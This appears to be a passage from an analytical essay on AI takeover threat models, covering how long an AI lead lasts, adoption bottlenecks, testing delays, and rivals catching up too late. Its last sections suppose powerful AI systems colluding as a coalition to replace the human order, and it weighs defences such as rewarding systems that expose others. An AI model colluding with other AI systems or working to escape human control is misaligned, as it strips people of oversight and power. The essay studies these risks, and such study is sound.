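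If they are right, a six-month lead in AI may end before it has much effect on the economy. A hospital that needs three years to reorganise around AI hardly benefits from having the best model for the first six months. In Sytsma's terms, ρ is small, because better technology does little to speed up its use.

Slow adoption can preserve a lead. A follower may obtain the leader's models within months and then need years to reorganise its hospitals and factories and change its laws. If the leader started earlier or removes these bottlenecks faster, the gap in deployment can grow even while both have the same AI. The steam engine also spread slowly, and countries diverged for generations after it appeared.

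The bottlenecks also vary by activity. Clinical trials can delay a new medicine, but a program that breaks into a computer network doesn't need anyone's approval. Bottlenecks are therefore a stronger argument against one country quickly outgrowing the world than against a sudden advantage in hacking.

### Who counts as a comparable rival?

People with AI assistants can match a more independent AI only if their assistants are nearly as capable, and they may not be. Suppose a government tests every new model for six months before trusting it with important decisions. If capability doubles every six months, its assistants are half as capable as the newest AI. If capability doubles every month, they are only 1/64 as capable, so the testing that protects the government from its own AI also leaves it exposed to someone else's. People who insist on approving each step lose more time.

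Correspondence chess makes a small lead in AI look less worrying than it is, because chess engines are already close to the limit of useful skill. Research, hacking and war have no known limit like this, so the side with the weaker AI may keep losing however much its AI improves.

As a partial answer, Barak and Edelman suggest that people could extract useful components from a long-term AI and use them as short-term tools, which would have most of its skill but not its goals. They also hope that people could use AI tools to build software that is provably secure against many attacks. A defender with such software would not need to match the attacker's intelligence. Both ideas could work, but people would have to carry them out before they faced a hostile AI much more capable than their own.

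Rivals can also catch up too late to undo the leader's gains. In the solar system example, the followers eventually have equally good technology but can't recover the energy that the leader has already claimed. A group that uses a few months' lead to take over a government can stop its opponents from getting better AI. Kokotajlo later focused less on decisive strategic advantages and more on points of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome, even if nobody has taken control yet.

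Rival AI systems might also fail to keep one another in check because they could act together. Suppose ten systems, owned by ten companies, each control 8% of an economy, and people control the remaining 20% directly. The systems are at parity by the usual measure, and none is large enough to dominate the others, but if they acted together they would control 80% of the economy.

Kokotajlo thinks the most plausible disaster is something like a coalition of powerful AI systems replacing the human order with one they prefer. This could happen even if no system had a decisive advantage over the others and none of their owners wanted it.

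Such a coalition would face the same problem as Davidson's 51 people, since a majority of its members could later turn on the rest. Systems with different goals might therefore prefer to side with people, especially if people can reward them for exposing the others. That protection is weaker if the systems are copies of the same model, or if capable models from different developers behave as similarly as they did in Ross and colleagues' trading experiment. One of Davidson's reasons a coalition might hold together was a shared ideology, which copies of one model could have from the start.
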